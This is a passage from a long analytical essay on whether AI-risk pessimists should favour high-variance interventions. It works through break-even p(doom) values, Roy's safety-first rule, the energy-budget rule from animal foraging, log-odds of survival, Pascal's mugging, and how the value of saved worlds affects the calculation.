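| Intervention, with an average of 49.5 and a spread of 19.3 | Break-even p(doom) |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of +5 points, 10% chance of −50 | 16% |
| Normal distribution | 52% |
| 90% chance of −6 points, 10% chance of +49 | 86% |

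Campaigners who hope for a complete ban on AI usually describe something like the last row, in which the campaign will probably do some damage but might achieve a great deal. The normal model would put the break-even point for such a gamble much too low. The 50% floor therefore does not always hold, but most of the interventions that violate it are ones that usually help, and few people would call those desperate measures.

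In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) derives a related approximation for investment returns. It compares two distributions with the same average and spread, one with a long tail of bad results and one with a long tail of good results. The first is more likely to clear a threshold within one standard deviation of the average, while the second is more likely to clear one farther above it. A small chance of a very good result therefore suits people whose threshold is still more than one standard deviation away after the intervention has widened the spread.

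### Roy's safety-first rule

Economists have studied the choice between risky options with a threshold since 1952, when A. D. Roy proposed that investors should minimize the probability of a disastrous return. Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, by which the probability of landing at least x standard deviations from the average is at most 1/x² for any distribution with a finite variance. If the disaster level is three standard deviations below the average, the probability of a return that low or lower is at most one in nine. Roy therefore advised investors to choose the asset whose average is the most standard deviations above the disaster level. As Pav notes, investors now call this number the Sharpe ratio, and for normal returns maximizing it minimizes the probability of disaster exactly. In the notation used here, it is −d.

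Roy's derivation assumes that the average is above the disaster level. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) states this as an explicit constraint on the investor's choice. For an investor with a comfortable margin above that level, a higher ratio lowers the upper limit on the risk of disaster. A pessimist about AI has an average below the threshold, where Chebyshev's inequality instead limits the probability of *survival* to at most 1/d². A wider spread raises this limit, but the actual probability of survival can still fall. In the counterexample with two crossings and T at 80, the intervention raises the limit from 14% to 56%, while the actual probability drops from 10% to zero.

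When the average is below the threshold, maximizing the ratio favors more volatile investments, which Pav treats as a known flaw of the Sharpe ratio. This preference is often a flaw for an investor, since losing half one's savings is much better than losing all of them, but it is correct for someone who cares only about clearing the threshold. *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (2025) applies the safety-first rule to public policy and presents it as the choice of a risk-averse planner, who picks the policy whose average is the most standard deviations above a target. If every available policy has an average below the target, the same formula can lead that planner to prefer more volatile policies.

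The ratio has another flaw that the crossing rule avoids. Pav compares an asset that has an average return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1% with an identical asset that also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a 25% bonus. The second asset is better, since it never pays less, but the bonus widens the spread enough to lower the ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995. Comparing distribution functions at the threshold can never penalize a free bonus.

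Roy's rule also treats all results on the same side of the threshold alike, so, as Pav points out, it does nothing to control the size of severe losses. If some catastrophes would be far worse than others, a pessimist who widens the spread may make the worst ones more likely, and that harm has to be counted in E, the value of all the other effects. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023), which looks for portfolios that will last through a planned series of withdrawals, describes one remedy from finance. Levy and Levy propose maximizing a weighted average of ordinary utility and the probability of clearing the threshold. Suppose utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 as Q goes from 0 to 100. The intervention in the first example lowers average utility by 0.1 and raises the probability of survival by 2.4 percentage points, so it is worth taking only if survival gets more than 80% of the weight.

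### The energy-budget rule

A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it can choose between two food sources with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. If the steady source will provide enough, the bird should take it. If not, the bird should take the variable source, because it can survive only if that source yields more than usual. Stephens formulated this energy-budget rule in 1981, following experiments by Caraco and colleagues.

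Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. The bird's reserves at dusk are normally distributed, and its probability of survival is 1 − Φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its average reserves fall short of what it needs. This is the threshold model with a = 0, so the break-even probability of death is exactly 50%. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, report a 1983 objection that birds should hardly ever gamble, because gambling improves a bird's odds only when its chance of dying that day is above 50%. The reply was that a bird can choose repeatedly. If early luck puts it back on course, it can switch to the steady source, which makes gambling less dangerous and worth trying more often. The 50% floor therefore also depends on treating the gamble as a single commitment. A public campaign is such a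 commitment to the extent that nobody can call it off once it has begun.

The best-known test used yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird. One feeding station always provided four millet seeds, and another provided either one or seven with equal probability. The birds chose the variable station 60% of the time at 1°C, when they needed more energy, and 37% of the time at 19°C. Their preference shifted in the predicted direction, but by much less than the all-or-nothing switch that the rule prescribes.

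Other results are less favorable to the rule. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. Twenty-four of the studies changed how well supplied the animals were, and 19 of those varied the amount of food. Fourteen found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true record was worse, because failures are harder to publish. When the delay before feeding varied instead of the amount, animals almost always preferred the variable option, and changing their energy supply made no convincing difference. Lim and colleagues count only 10 studies that support the rule in a later set of 35, from a 2013 review by Kacelnik and Mouden. Eight found consistent risk aversion, as a rival theory based on animals' perception of quantities predicts. More recently, in *Risk preferences depend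 on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky food patches when the journey between patches was short, and became indifferent to the risk, rather than seeking it, when the journey was long.

These failures don't refute the arithmetic, which describes what a bird should do to survive, not what birds actually do. Lim and colleagues argue that far from the threshold, the choice makes so little difference to survival that natural selection only weakly favors the better option. Kacelnik and Bateson question whether the juncos knew the odds. A bird would need 96 visits to the variable station to estimate the chance of a good result to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, but many of the juncos seem to have settled on a preference after eight. They also describe models in which a bird can starve during the day as well as overnight. In some of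 these, it should avoid the gamble even when it is short of what it needs for the night, because a bad result could kill it before dusk. An intervention against AI risk can have the same problem if it might cause a catastrophe sooner in another way.

A second threshold can have the opposite effect. Lim and colleagues consider a bird that needs reserves of 1 to survive and 3 to reproduce. If the steady source gives it 2.9, it is certain to survive but cannot breed. A variable source with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 gives it a 97% chance of surviving and a 46% chance of breeding, so gambling may be better even though the bird was in no danger. Somebody who expects humanity to survive AI but fall just short of a good future is in a similar position. Since existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's future, this person's p(doom) may be well above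 50% even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

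## Counting progress in log-odds of survival

The quality scale Q has no natural unit, a problem that log-odds of survival avoid. The log-odds are

L = ln(S/(1 − S)).

L is zero when survival and doom are equally likely, about −2.2 when p(doom) is 90%, and about −4.6 when it is 99%. In an essay posted on April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that people working on AI risk measure their efforts by how much they raise L. He thought doom was almost certain, and wanted a goal people could still make progress toward without deceiving themselves about the odds, which he called dying with dignity. Some readers wondered whether he was serious because he posted the essay on April Fools' Day, but *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a forum post written in reply, reports that he said much the same on other days.

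### The logistic success curve

Solving for S gives

S = 1/(1 + e^(−L)),

an S-shaped curve that Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. It is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, with a slope of S(1 − S). Adding 0.1 to L raises the probability of survival by 2.5 percentage points if it was 50%, but by only 0.1 points if it was 1%, and by a thousandth of a point if it was 0.01%. Somebody near the bottom who counts in percentage points will therefore hardly see any progress, however good the work is.

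Yudkowsky's example is a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", which he counts as one bit. Strictly, a bit is a doubling of the *odds*, or 0.69 on the natural-log scale. The two are nearly the same when survival is very unlikely, but going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six, which is 2.6 bits. The slope of the curve also affected how hard he worked. He wrote that he fought hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when survival seemed about 50% likely.

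Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked the unit, because people with very different values of p(doom) can use it and agree on how much progress has been made. He imagined a major research breakthrough that lowered his own p(doom) from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, Christiano's gain is ten times Yudkowsky's. In log-odds, the gains are 0.81 and 0.70, so the two nearly agree about how much progress the research made. They still disagree about how much it raises the probability of survival, which is what matters when the research has downsides.

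A different commenter explained why such agreement might be more than a coincidence, using what amounts to the threshold model with a slightly different bell curve. Suppose that the quality of research follows a logistic distribution and that extra work moves the average. If μ is the average and c the width of the distribution, then

L = (μ − T)/c.

Each unit of quality adds 1/c to the log-odds of survival, wherever the threshold T is. So an optimist who thinks T is close and a pessimist who thinks it is far away should agree on how much the same work adds to the log-odds.

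That result depends on the logistic shape. *Logistic regression is not fucked*, a defense of a common statistical method, concedes that there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer the logistic distribution to the normal one, but points out that the two curves look essentially the same after rescaling. They do near the middle, but they differ a good deal far from the threshold, where pessimists think humanity is. If quality is normally distributed, raising the average by one standard deviation adds 1.7 to the log-odds when the average starts one standard deviation below the threshold and 2.8 when it starts three below, so the pessimist should credit the work with more log-odds than the optimist does.

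### When a random shift raises the probability of survival

Suppose an intervention changes L by a random amount with an average of −m and a standard deviation of s. If m is positive, the intervention lowers the log-odds on average, but it can still raise the probability of survival, because the logistic curve bends upward wherever S is below 50%. Starting from a 10% chance of survival, adding 1 to L raises S by 13 percentage points, while subtracting 1 lowers it by only 6. At 90% the gain is 6 points and the loss is 13, and at 50% they are equal.

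For small shifts, the change in the probability of survival is approximately

S(1 − S) × [−m + (1 − 2S)s²/2].

The first term in the brackets is the average shift. The second comes from the curvature, which is positive when S is below 50% and negative when it is above. Since S is 1 − p, we can replace 1 − 2S with 2p − 1. The bracket is then positive when (p − 1/2)s² is greater than m, so the break-even p(doom) is

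p* ≈ 1/2 + m/s².

With m at 0.1 and s at 0.5, m/s² is 0.4 and p* is about 90%.

The simplest gamble with these values is equally likely to add 0.4 to L or subtract 0.6 from it, which multiplies the odds of survival by 1.49 or 0.55. Its exact break-even point is 90.8%. The table gives exact values for other 50-50 gambles, and the formula is within about 1 percentage point of all of them.

| Average loss of log-odds, m | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
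|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.05 | never | 70% | 55% |
| 0.1 | never | 91% | 59% |
| 0.2 | never | never | 69% |

"Never" means that no degree of pessimism is enough to justify the intervention, which happens when m/s² is greater than about 1/2. When S is small, it is almost equal to e^L, so a given shift in L multiplies the probability of survival by nearly the same factor however small S is. If the shifts are normally distributed, the average factor is e^(−m + s²/2). This exceeds 1 only when s² is greater than 2m, whether p(doom) is 99% or 99.9999%.

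In the normal threshold model, every intervention that widened the spread had a break-even point below 100%, even if only barely. This is because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster, so a little extra spread eventually outweighs any drop in the average. That isn't guaranteed with a logistic distribution, whose tail thins out at a steady rate. Extreme pessimists therefore reach different conclusions depending on which distribution they use, even though the two curves look alike and nobody has data on the part where they differ.

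Even a gamble that passes the test may gain little. At a p(doom) of 50%, the gamble with m at 0.1 and s at 0.5 lowers the probability of survival by 2.3 percentage points. At the 2023 commenter's 77% it lowers it by 0.5 points, and at their 89% by 0.04. It can raise the probability by at most about 0.04 points, at a p(doom) of around 95%. Someone who takes this gamble because they overestimate p(doom) therefore risks losing far more than they could gain if their estimate were right.

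### Two aims that sound the same

"Maximize the log-odds of survival" can mean two things. One is to calculate the overall probability of survival under each option and choose the option with the highest log-odds. Because L always rises with S, this is the same as maximizing the probability of survival, and someone who does it will accept some interventions with a positive m. The other is to average the log-odds across the possible results of each intervention. That average falls by m whatever s is, so someone who maximizes *expected* log-odds rejects every intervention with a positive m, however likely doom is.

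*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim of maximizing log-odds but argues that talk of dying is demotivating. It recommends thinking like a losing player in the card game Magic: The Gathering, who plans around "outs", the draws that could still win the game. Suppose the player can make a safe move that leaves a 2% chance of winning, or a risky one that leaves a 50% chance if the right card comes, which happens one time in ten, and a 0.1% chance otherwise. The risky move wins 5.1% of the time, so a good player makes it. But its expected log-odds are −6.2, against −3.9 for the safe move, so a player who maximized expected log-odds would make the safe move.

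Commenters on the post worried that the comparison would encourage rash plans. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. A desperate plan may destroy chances its supporters never noticed, which would make the true m larger than the one they put into the formula. The post says that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and Yudkowsky's essay rejects unethical schemes for similar reasons.

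### The objection that expected log-odds is incoherent

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that expected log-odds cannot be a rational aim. An even lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55%, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But the lottery's two log-odds average −5.75, which is worse than the −5.29 for a sure 0.5%. If the person instead treats the lottery as a single 0.55% chance, its log-odds are −5.20, and it ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether the lottery is settled before or after the person takes the logarithm, although humanity's chance of survival is the same either way. This conflicts with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, on which this timing should not matter.

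More strangely, the person may give something up to avoid learning their chance of survival. Suppose they already face the lottery and someone offers to tell them which chance they have. Learning the answer cannot change the average probability of survival, but it lowers expected log-odds from −5.20 to −5.75, so a maximizer of expected log-odds would refuse to hear it, even if the information might be useful.

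When the chance of survival is above 50%, the effect reverses. Someone who maximizes expected log-odds would choose an even lottery between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of survival over a guaranteed 99.5% chance, although the lottery's overall chance is only 99.45%. Maximizing expected log-odds makes pessimists cautious and optimists reckless, the opposite of what maximizing the probability of survival recommends in this model.

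In *Gambling with Death*, Stefánsson (2017) objects to an implication of the standard axioms, that a given change in the risk of a bad outcome has the same value whatever the initial risk. He considers this too strict and argues that a decision theory without this implication handles a life-and-death gamble better. If he is right, a person could reasonably care more about going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival than from 50% to 51%. That would make an aim similar to log-odds easier to defend, but it gives no reason to choose the logarithm in particular.

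### Log-odds as a short-run guide

According to the reply, the objection is right that the probability of survival is what counts in the end, but log-odds are still a good guide to individual choices when many more are to come. A gambler with a long evening ahead should likewise bet only a fraction of their money.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the mathematics of such betting in 1956. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives the example of a double-or-nothing bet with a 60% chance of winning, on which Kelly's formula says to stake 20% of one's money each time. Over 100 rounds with 60 wins, this multiplies the money by about 7.5. Staking 40% each time loses about a fifth of it. Staking everything has the highest average return, but the first loss wipes out all the money. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* explains that the derivation assumes the share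 of bets won will be very close to the probability of winning. That assumption is reasonable over hundreds of bets but not over three.

Survival can work the same way. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving and a series of opportunities to act. Each time, people can choose a steady project that adds 0.1 to L or a gamble that is equally likely to add or subtract 0.7.

| Number of occasions | Survival with steady projects only | Survival with gambles only |
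|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 99.5% | about 26% |

The gambles are better with one occasion or ten, but the steady projects are far better with a hundred. In that case, a person who chose whichever option added more to expected log-odds would have been right. According to the reply, this requires further opportunities to gain log-odds, no later opportunity to gain a large amount of probability at once, and enough time to climb out of the flat part of the curve. Once humanity is out of it, this guide no longer applies. The objector granted that log-odds might be useful in this way and compared them to the points that programmers give a game-playing AI for clearing levels or finding keys, when the real aim is to finish the game.

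But the objector also pointed out that anyone who expects a hundred steady gains should already be optimistic. In the last row of the table, the chance of survival with steady projects is 99.5%, so a person who expects those projects to happen cannot also say that humanity's chance is 1%. The 1% would have to be the chance of survival if nobody carries them out.

A consistent pessimist must expect something to cancel the gains, as Yudkowsky did when he predicted that a handful of projects would contribute a few bits and that a good deal of unexpected bad news would follow. Suppose worsening circumstances lower the log-odds by 0.1 on each of the hundred occasions. The steady projects only offset this loss, so the chance of survival stays at 1%. The gambles lose 10 units of log-odds on average over the whole period, yet they end in survival about 2% of the time. Having many occasions left favors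 steady work only if that work is expected to get humanity out of the flat part of the curve, and someone who expects that should not have a p(doom) of 99%.

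## The rare worlds in which the intervention decides the outcome

In most possible worlds, the intervention makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The exceptions are the pivotal worlds, which it either saves or ruins. Their total probability is rp + h(1 − p), where rp is the probability of a saved world and h(1 − p) is the probability of a ruined one. For example, the campaign with a rescue rate of 1% and a harm rate of 10% is pivotal in about 2% of worlds when p(doom) is 89%.

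In the 2023 debate, the researcher was suspicious of pessimists who defend a harmful action by pointing to a tiny fraction of worlds. The rarity of worlds in which the action decides the outcome limits how much it can achieve, but has much less bearing on whether it helps or hurts.

### Why rarity cancels out

The threshold model makes this precise. Suppose that T lies d standard deviations above the average of Q, and that an intervention lowers the average by a small amount, a, and multiplies the spread by a k only just above 1. We can picture this as moving every outcome slightly. An outcome right at T moves down by a because the average falls, and up by (k − 1)d because the spread stretches. Its neighbors move by almost the same distance. The share of outcomes that cross the threshold is therefore roughly that distance times the density of Q at T, which is the height of the bell curve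 there. If φ(d) is this height, the probability of survival changes by about

φ(d) × [(k − 1)d − a].

The lower average reduces the chance of clearing the threshold by φ(d) × a, and the wider spread raises it by φ(d) × (k − 1)d. The density φ(d) multiplies both, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The intervention therefore helps under the same condition as before, d > a/(k − 1), however few worlds lie near the threshold.

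The density of outcomes near T still determines the size of the effect. With a at 0.01 and k at 1.01, the break-even p(doom) is 84.1%. At a p(doom) of 50%, the intervention lowers the probability of survival by 0.4 percentage points. At 97.7%, it raises that probability by 0.05 points, and at 99.997% by only 0.0004 points, because hardly any outcomes are close enough to T for a small change to move them across it.

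Uncertainty about how hard the problem is reduces the effect further. If Q follows a logistic distribution, the density at T is proportional to S(1 − S), and someone unsure of the underlying chance of survival should average S(1 − S) over the possibilities. Forethought shows that this average equals S(1 − S) for the overall S, minus the variance of the person's beliefs about the underlying chance. Suppose a person is 90% sure that humanity's chance is 1% and gives the other 10% to a chance of 91%, so their overall S is 10%. A project that added 0.1 to the log-odds of the underlying chance would raise S by about 0.17 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 if they were certain that the chance was 10%.

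### The largest gain and the largest loss

The approximation fails for bigger interventions, but the gain still shrinks at extreme values of p. The intervention that lowers the average by half a standard deviation and multiplies the spread by 1.5 helps most at a p(doom) of 96%, where it raises the probability of survival by 2.7 points, from 4.0% to 6.7%. It does the most harm at a p(doom) of 17%, where it lowers that probability by 21 points, from 83% to 62%.

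The loss is so much larger because both changes do harm at 17%, while at 96% they partly offset each other. At 96%, the wider spread alone would have added about 8 points, but the lower average removes more than 5 of them.

The 2.7 points are the share of worlds saved minus the share ruined, and the model doesn't determine how many worlds' outcomes the intervention changes. If the intervention moves every outcome further from the average in proportion to its existing distance, it saves 2.7% of worlds and ruins none. If it adds random variation unrelated to how things were going, it saves about 4.8% and ruins about 2.1%. The difference matters only to people who give more weight to a world ruined than to a world saved.

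### When p(doom) is too high

Above a p(doom) of 96%, the intervention adds less to the chance of survival as p(doom) rises. The gain is 2.0 percentage points at 99%, 0.7 at 99.9%, 0.24 at 99.99% and 0.07 at 99.999%. But the money the intervention costs, the trust it uses up and the harm it does to people alive today don't shrink along with humanity's chances. Measured in log-odds, the intervention seems to get better over the same range, because it multiplies the chance of survival by 3, 8, 25 and 75.

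We can measure these other harms in points of survival. A harm is worth 1 point if a person would accept a chance of survival 1 percentage point lower to avoid it. In the earlier notation, the total is −E/V, where E is the value of all the other effects and V is the value of survival over doom. The intervention is worth making only if it raises the chance of survival by more than this total, so p has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

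| Other costs, in points of survival | Range of p(doom) in which the intervention is worth making |
|---|---|
| None | above 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 84.4% to 99.998% |
| 1 | 87.3% to 99.8% |
| 2 | 91% to 99% |
| 3 | never |

At the 2023 commenter's private estimate of 89%, the gain is 1.5 points, so the intervention is justified if its other downsides amount to less than that.

The simple calculation with fixed rescue and harm rates had no upper limit on p, because the gain keeps growing until p reaches 100%. In the threshold model, raising p pushes T farther away, so the intervention saves a smaller share of the doomed worlds. Which model fits depends on why a person is pessimistic. Someone who expects humanity to fall far short should expect the upper limit to apply, but they need not if they think one particular mistake will prove fatal and the intervention has a fixed chance of preventing it.

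The limit depends mostly on how much survival is worth. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive counted, raising the chance of survival by 1 percentage point would be worth 80 million lives, and an intervention could easily do more harm than good. Many people who worry about extinction use a far larger figure. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, the intervention in the table would be worth 100 million lives until humanity's default chance of survival fell to about one in a quadrillion. Nobody knows the shape of the distribution that far out, so the calculation multiplies an enormous value by a made-up probability.

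### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that it seems to outweigh the wallet even after you multiply the reward by the tiny chance that the promise is true. Most people think handing over the wallet would be a mistake, though they disagree about why.

People who work on AI risk sometimes answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that p(doom) is high, so the probabilities involved aren't tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this doesn't answer the charge. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet, and adds that this can't be a mugging because the probability of hell is 50%. That probability doesn't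 make the offer any better, because what matters is the chance that handing over your wallet changes the outcome, and this is negligible however the coin is weighted.

The argument is correct, and it applies especially to desperate measures, whose supporters often cite a high p(doom) as though that alone justified them. It doesn't show that work on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging. Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough that it isn't, partly because most of his readers are only a few acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

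One commenter replied that people usually cite a high p(doom) when discussing what governments should do, and that it is reasonable to assume government action could make a large difference. Thornley agreed about governments but not about individuals. Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people each have a negligible chance of making the difference but together would cut p(doom) noticeably, it would be foolish for all of them to do nothing for fear of falling for a Pascal's mugging.

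In the running example, at a p(doom) of 95%, the campaign raises the probability of survival by 0.45 percentage points. If 10,000 people contribute equally, each raises it by about one in 2.2 million. Lewis (2023) notes in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that society routinely acts on odds like these. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one airline flight in a million, but people admire pilots who train for emergencies they will probably never see.

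However, harm adds up in the same way. At 89% the campaign lowers the probability of survival by about 0.2 points, and each of the 10,000 participants is responsible for a share of that loss. Anyone who takes a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world seriously should also take the same chance of ruining it seriously.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Some cases really are extreme, and no theory handles them comfortably. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like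 an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

On a *reckless* theory, every swap in the series is an improvement, so any certain good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something sufficiently large. On a *timid* theory, one of the swaps is not an improvement, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The remaining option is to deny transitivity, so that every swap can be an improvement even though the final ticket is no better than the first.

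Timidity has implausible consequences. The simplest version puts a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. The importance of helping a billion people could then depend on how well things are going in distant galaxies, since these might already have brought the total close to the ceiling. Another version, tail discounting, ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option up to some small probability, except to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas object that near the cut-off, a trillionth of a percentage point of probability can then matter more than any number of lives. Recklessness also has problems, including conflicts with the principle that an option is better if it is certain to turn out better.

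If value has a ceiling, V can't grow without limit, so the intervention's other drawbacks count for more and the upper limit on p falls. Under a reckless theory, V can grow so large that the upper limit on p almost disappears.

Tail discounting makes surprisingly little difference because it ignores improbable outcomes, not small changes in an outcome's probability. At a p(doom) of 95%, survival has a 5% chance, which is not in the tail, so even a one-in-2.2-million improvement counts in full. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, then for the intervention in the table, survival would stay below it only if humanity's default chance were worse than about one in 500 million. Someone with a p(doom) of 89% or even 99.9% who rejects Pascalian reasoning by discounting tails therefore still has to do the ordinary calculation.

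A limit on how *bad* outcomes can be matters more here. Beckstead and Thomas show that such a limit makes people reckless about disasters. Once things are nearly as bad as the limit allows, making them vastly worse counts for almost nothing, and a small benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. The argument for desperate measures has the same structure, since it counts every doomed world as equally bad. That is reasonable if doom always means quick extinction. But if some forms of doom involve lasting and widespread suffering, anyone who counts them all as equally bad will accept gambles they should reject.

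### What the saved worlds are like

So far, we have assumed that every surviving world has the same value. *Which World Gets Saved* questions this assumption. Trammell asks us to suppose that people will either become steadily more peaceful or always remain prone to violence, and that we don't know which. An asteroid would be equally likely to destroy either kind of world, while nuclear war would mostly destroy the violent ones. Preventing nuclear war therefore saves worse worlds, on average, than deflecting asteroids does. If a violent future were worse than no future, preventing the war could even be bad.

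This changes the break-even condition. Let doom have a value of zero, and let V_s and V_r be the average values of the worlds that the intervention saves and of those it ruins. The intervention then raises expected value when

p/(1 − p) > (h/r) × (V_r/V_s).

For the campaign with an h/r of 10, p* is 90.9% if the saved worlds are as valuable as the ruined ones, 95.2% if they are half as valuable, and 83.3% if they are twice as valuable.

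It isn't obvious which is more likely. A world that needed a public campaign to stop its AI companies probably had reckless companies and weak regulators, and it may face the next dangerous technology with the same institutions. But if the campaign produced an international ban that held, that world's countries have also shown an unusual ability to act together. Trammell raises the open question of how much we should infer from the success of the early steps in any multi-step plan about the quality of the world that results.

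A high p(doom) also changes which kinds of worlds survive by default. If doom is 20% likely, humanity can survive while everything goes more or less as expected. If doom is 95% likely, survival probably requires something strange, such as a coup, a war that destroys the data centers, or an economic collapse that ends AI research for a generation. These worlds have little in common. Giving governments more power over AI companies might be good in a world that survived because its governments acted wisely, but bad in one that survived because they started a war.

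A pessimist should be careful about borrowing a harm rate from optimists. An optimist who says that a campaign would doom 10% of surviving worlds is picturing worlds where patient safety research succeeds and a backlash might spoil it. If the pessimist's surviving worlds are mostly ones where a war or a collapse stopped AI, the campaign may have little safety research to spoil, and those worlds may also be worth less. Both points favor the campaign. They don't apply to a pessimist who thinks survival depends on a lucky technical success, because a world saved that way could be ordinary in every other respect and have a good deal to lose.

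Forethought's *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as the probability of survival multiplied by the future's value given survival. It notes that the action that most increases one factor is unlikely to be the one that most increases the product. For instance, a ban that required permanent worldwide surveillance might make survival much more likely but reduce the value of the future if we survive.

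### If the danger does not end

The value of surviving also depends on later extinction risk. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which each century of human life has value v and the same risk of extinction, x. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − x)/x. This equals the value of four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

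In this model, lowering the risk this century by an absolute amount f is worth fv/x. Each percentage point is worth less when risk is high, because humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this century. For someone who expects a 90% risk in every century, an extra percentage point of survival this century is worth 0.011 centuries of civilization, or about 13 months.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it gets through. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries. But this works only if the dangerous period is short. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1%. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth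 a tenth of a century. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend should do a lot to get through it. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, though he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period. That possibility is central for AI pessimists. If the first superhuman systems either destroy humanity or help protect it from later dangers, humanity faces the danger only once, rather than again with every new generation of systems.

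Humanity can survive a pause in AI development and still face the same danger when it ends, so the rescue rate depends on the period that p(doom) covers. If p(doom) covers all future AI catastrophes, a world that survives to 2040 because of a pause but that AI destroys in 2045 does not count as saved. If p(doom) covers only the next 15 years, that world counts as saved, but the value of survival must be lower to reflect what may follow. It is a mistake to combine the higher rescue rate from the short period with the higher value of survival from the long one.

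### Planning for better-than-expected worlds

Pessimists can also respond to the scarcity of pivotal worlds by choosing projects that would work if the situation were better than they think. The logistic curve is steepest where survival is about 50% likely, so a given increase in log-odds raises the chance of survival most there. Suppose a person assigns 90% probability to humanity having a 1% chance of survival and 10% to it having a 50% chance. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds only in the hopeful case raises the overall chance of survival by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for one that adds the same amount only in the bleak case. This person should work on the hopeful case despite thinking it unlikely. By the same reasoning, someone with a p(doom) well below 50% should prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect.

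The advice holds only if progress is equally easy in both cases and other people haven't already done the useful work in one of them. It is also easy to abuse. A plan that depends on five independent pieces of luck, each with even odds, matters in only 3% of worlds, and people who get used to assuming good luck may lose track of how many assumptions they have made.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 post by a pessimist, applies a similar idea to decisions that don't affect the risk. The writer and their spouse sold their shares in AI companies, partly because they expect that if they are alive to spend the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares will probably be worthless. The writer has also planted avocado trees, which take about a decade to bear fruit. The writer distinguishes these preparations from attempts to change the odds of survival, and accepts that lower odds are a reason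 to put less effort into long-term benefits and more into enjoying the present.

A project aimed at the hopeful case wastes effort if the bleak case turns out to be true, but it need not make survival less likely in either case. Desperate measures are often aimed at the bleak case instead. In the earlier example, the intervention helped if the problem was hard and did harm if the problem was manageable, which is when things were going better than the pessimist expected.

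A high-variance intervention can avoid this conflict if it mainly amplifies whatever is already happening. If the intervention with a peak gain of 2.7 points pushes each outcome further from the average, every world it saves was already doing better than about 93% of the others, and the worlds it makes worse were doomed anyway. Extra money for whichever safety projects show the best early results might work this way, but a campaign that could discredit safety research just as it was starting to succeed would not.

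## How errors in the estimates change the answer

Few people are entirely sure of their own p(doom). Somebody may find the case for pessimism convincing and still think the optimists could be right. Suppose a pessimistic view puts p at 96% and an optimistic one puts it at 20%, and consider again the intervention that lowers the average of Q by half a standard deviation and multiplies its spread by 1.5. It raises the probability of survival by 2.7 percentage points on the pessimistic view and lowers it by 21 points on the optimistic one. A person whose credence in the pessimistic view is c breaks even when

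2.7c = 21(1 − c),

which gives a c of about 89%. Someone who is 80% sure of the pessimistic view should therefore reject the intervention, even though they think it would probably help.

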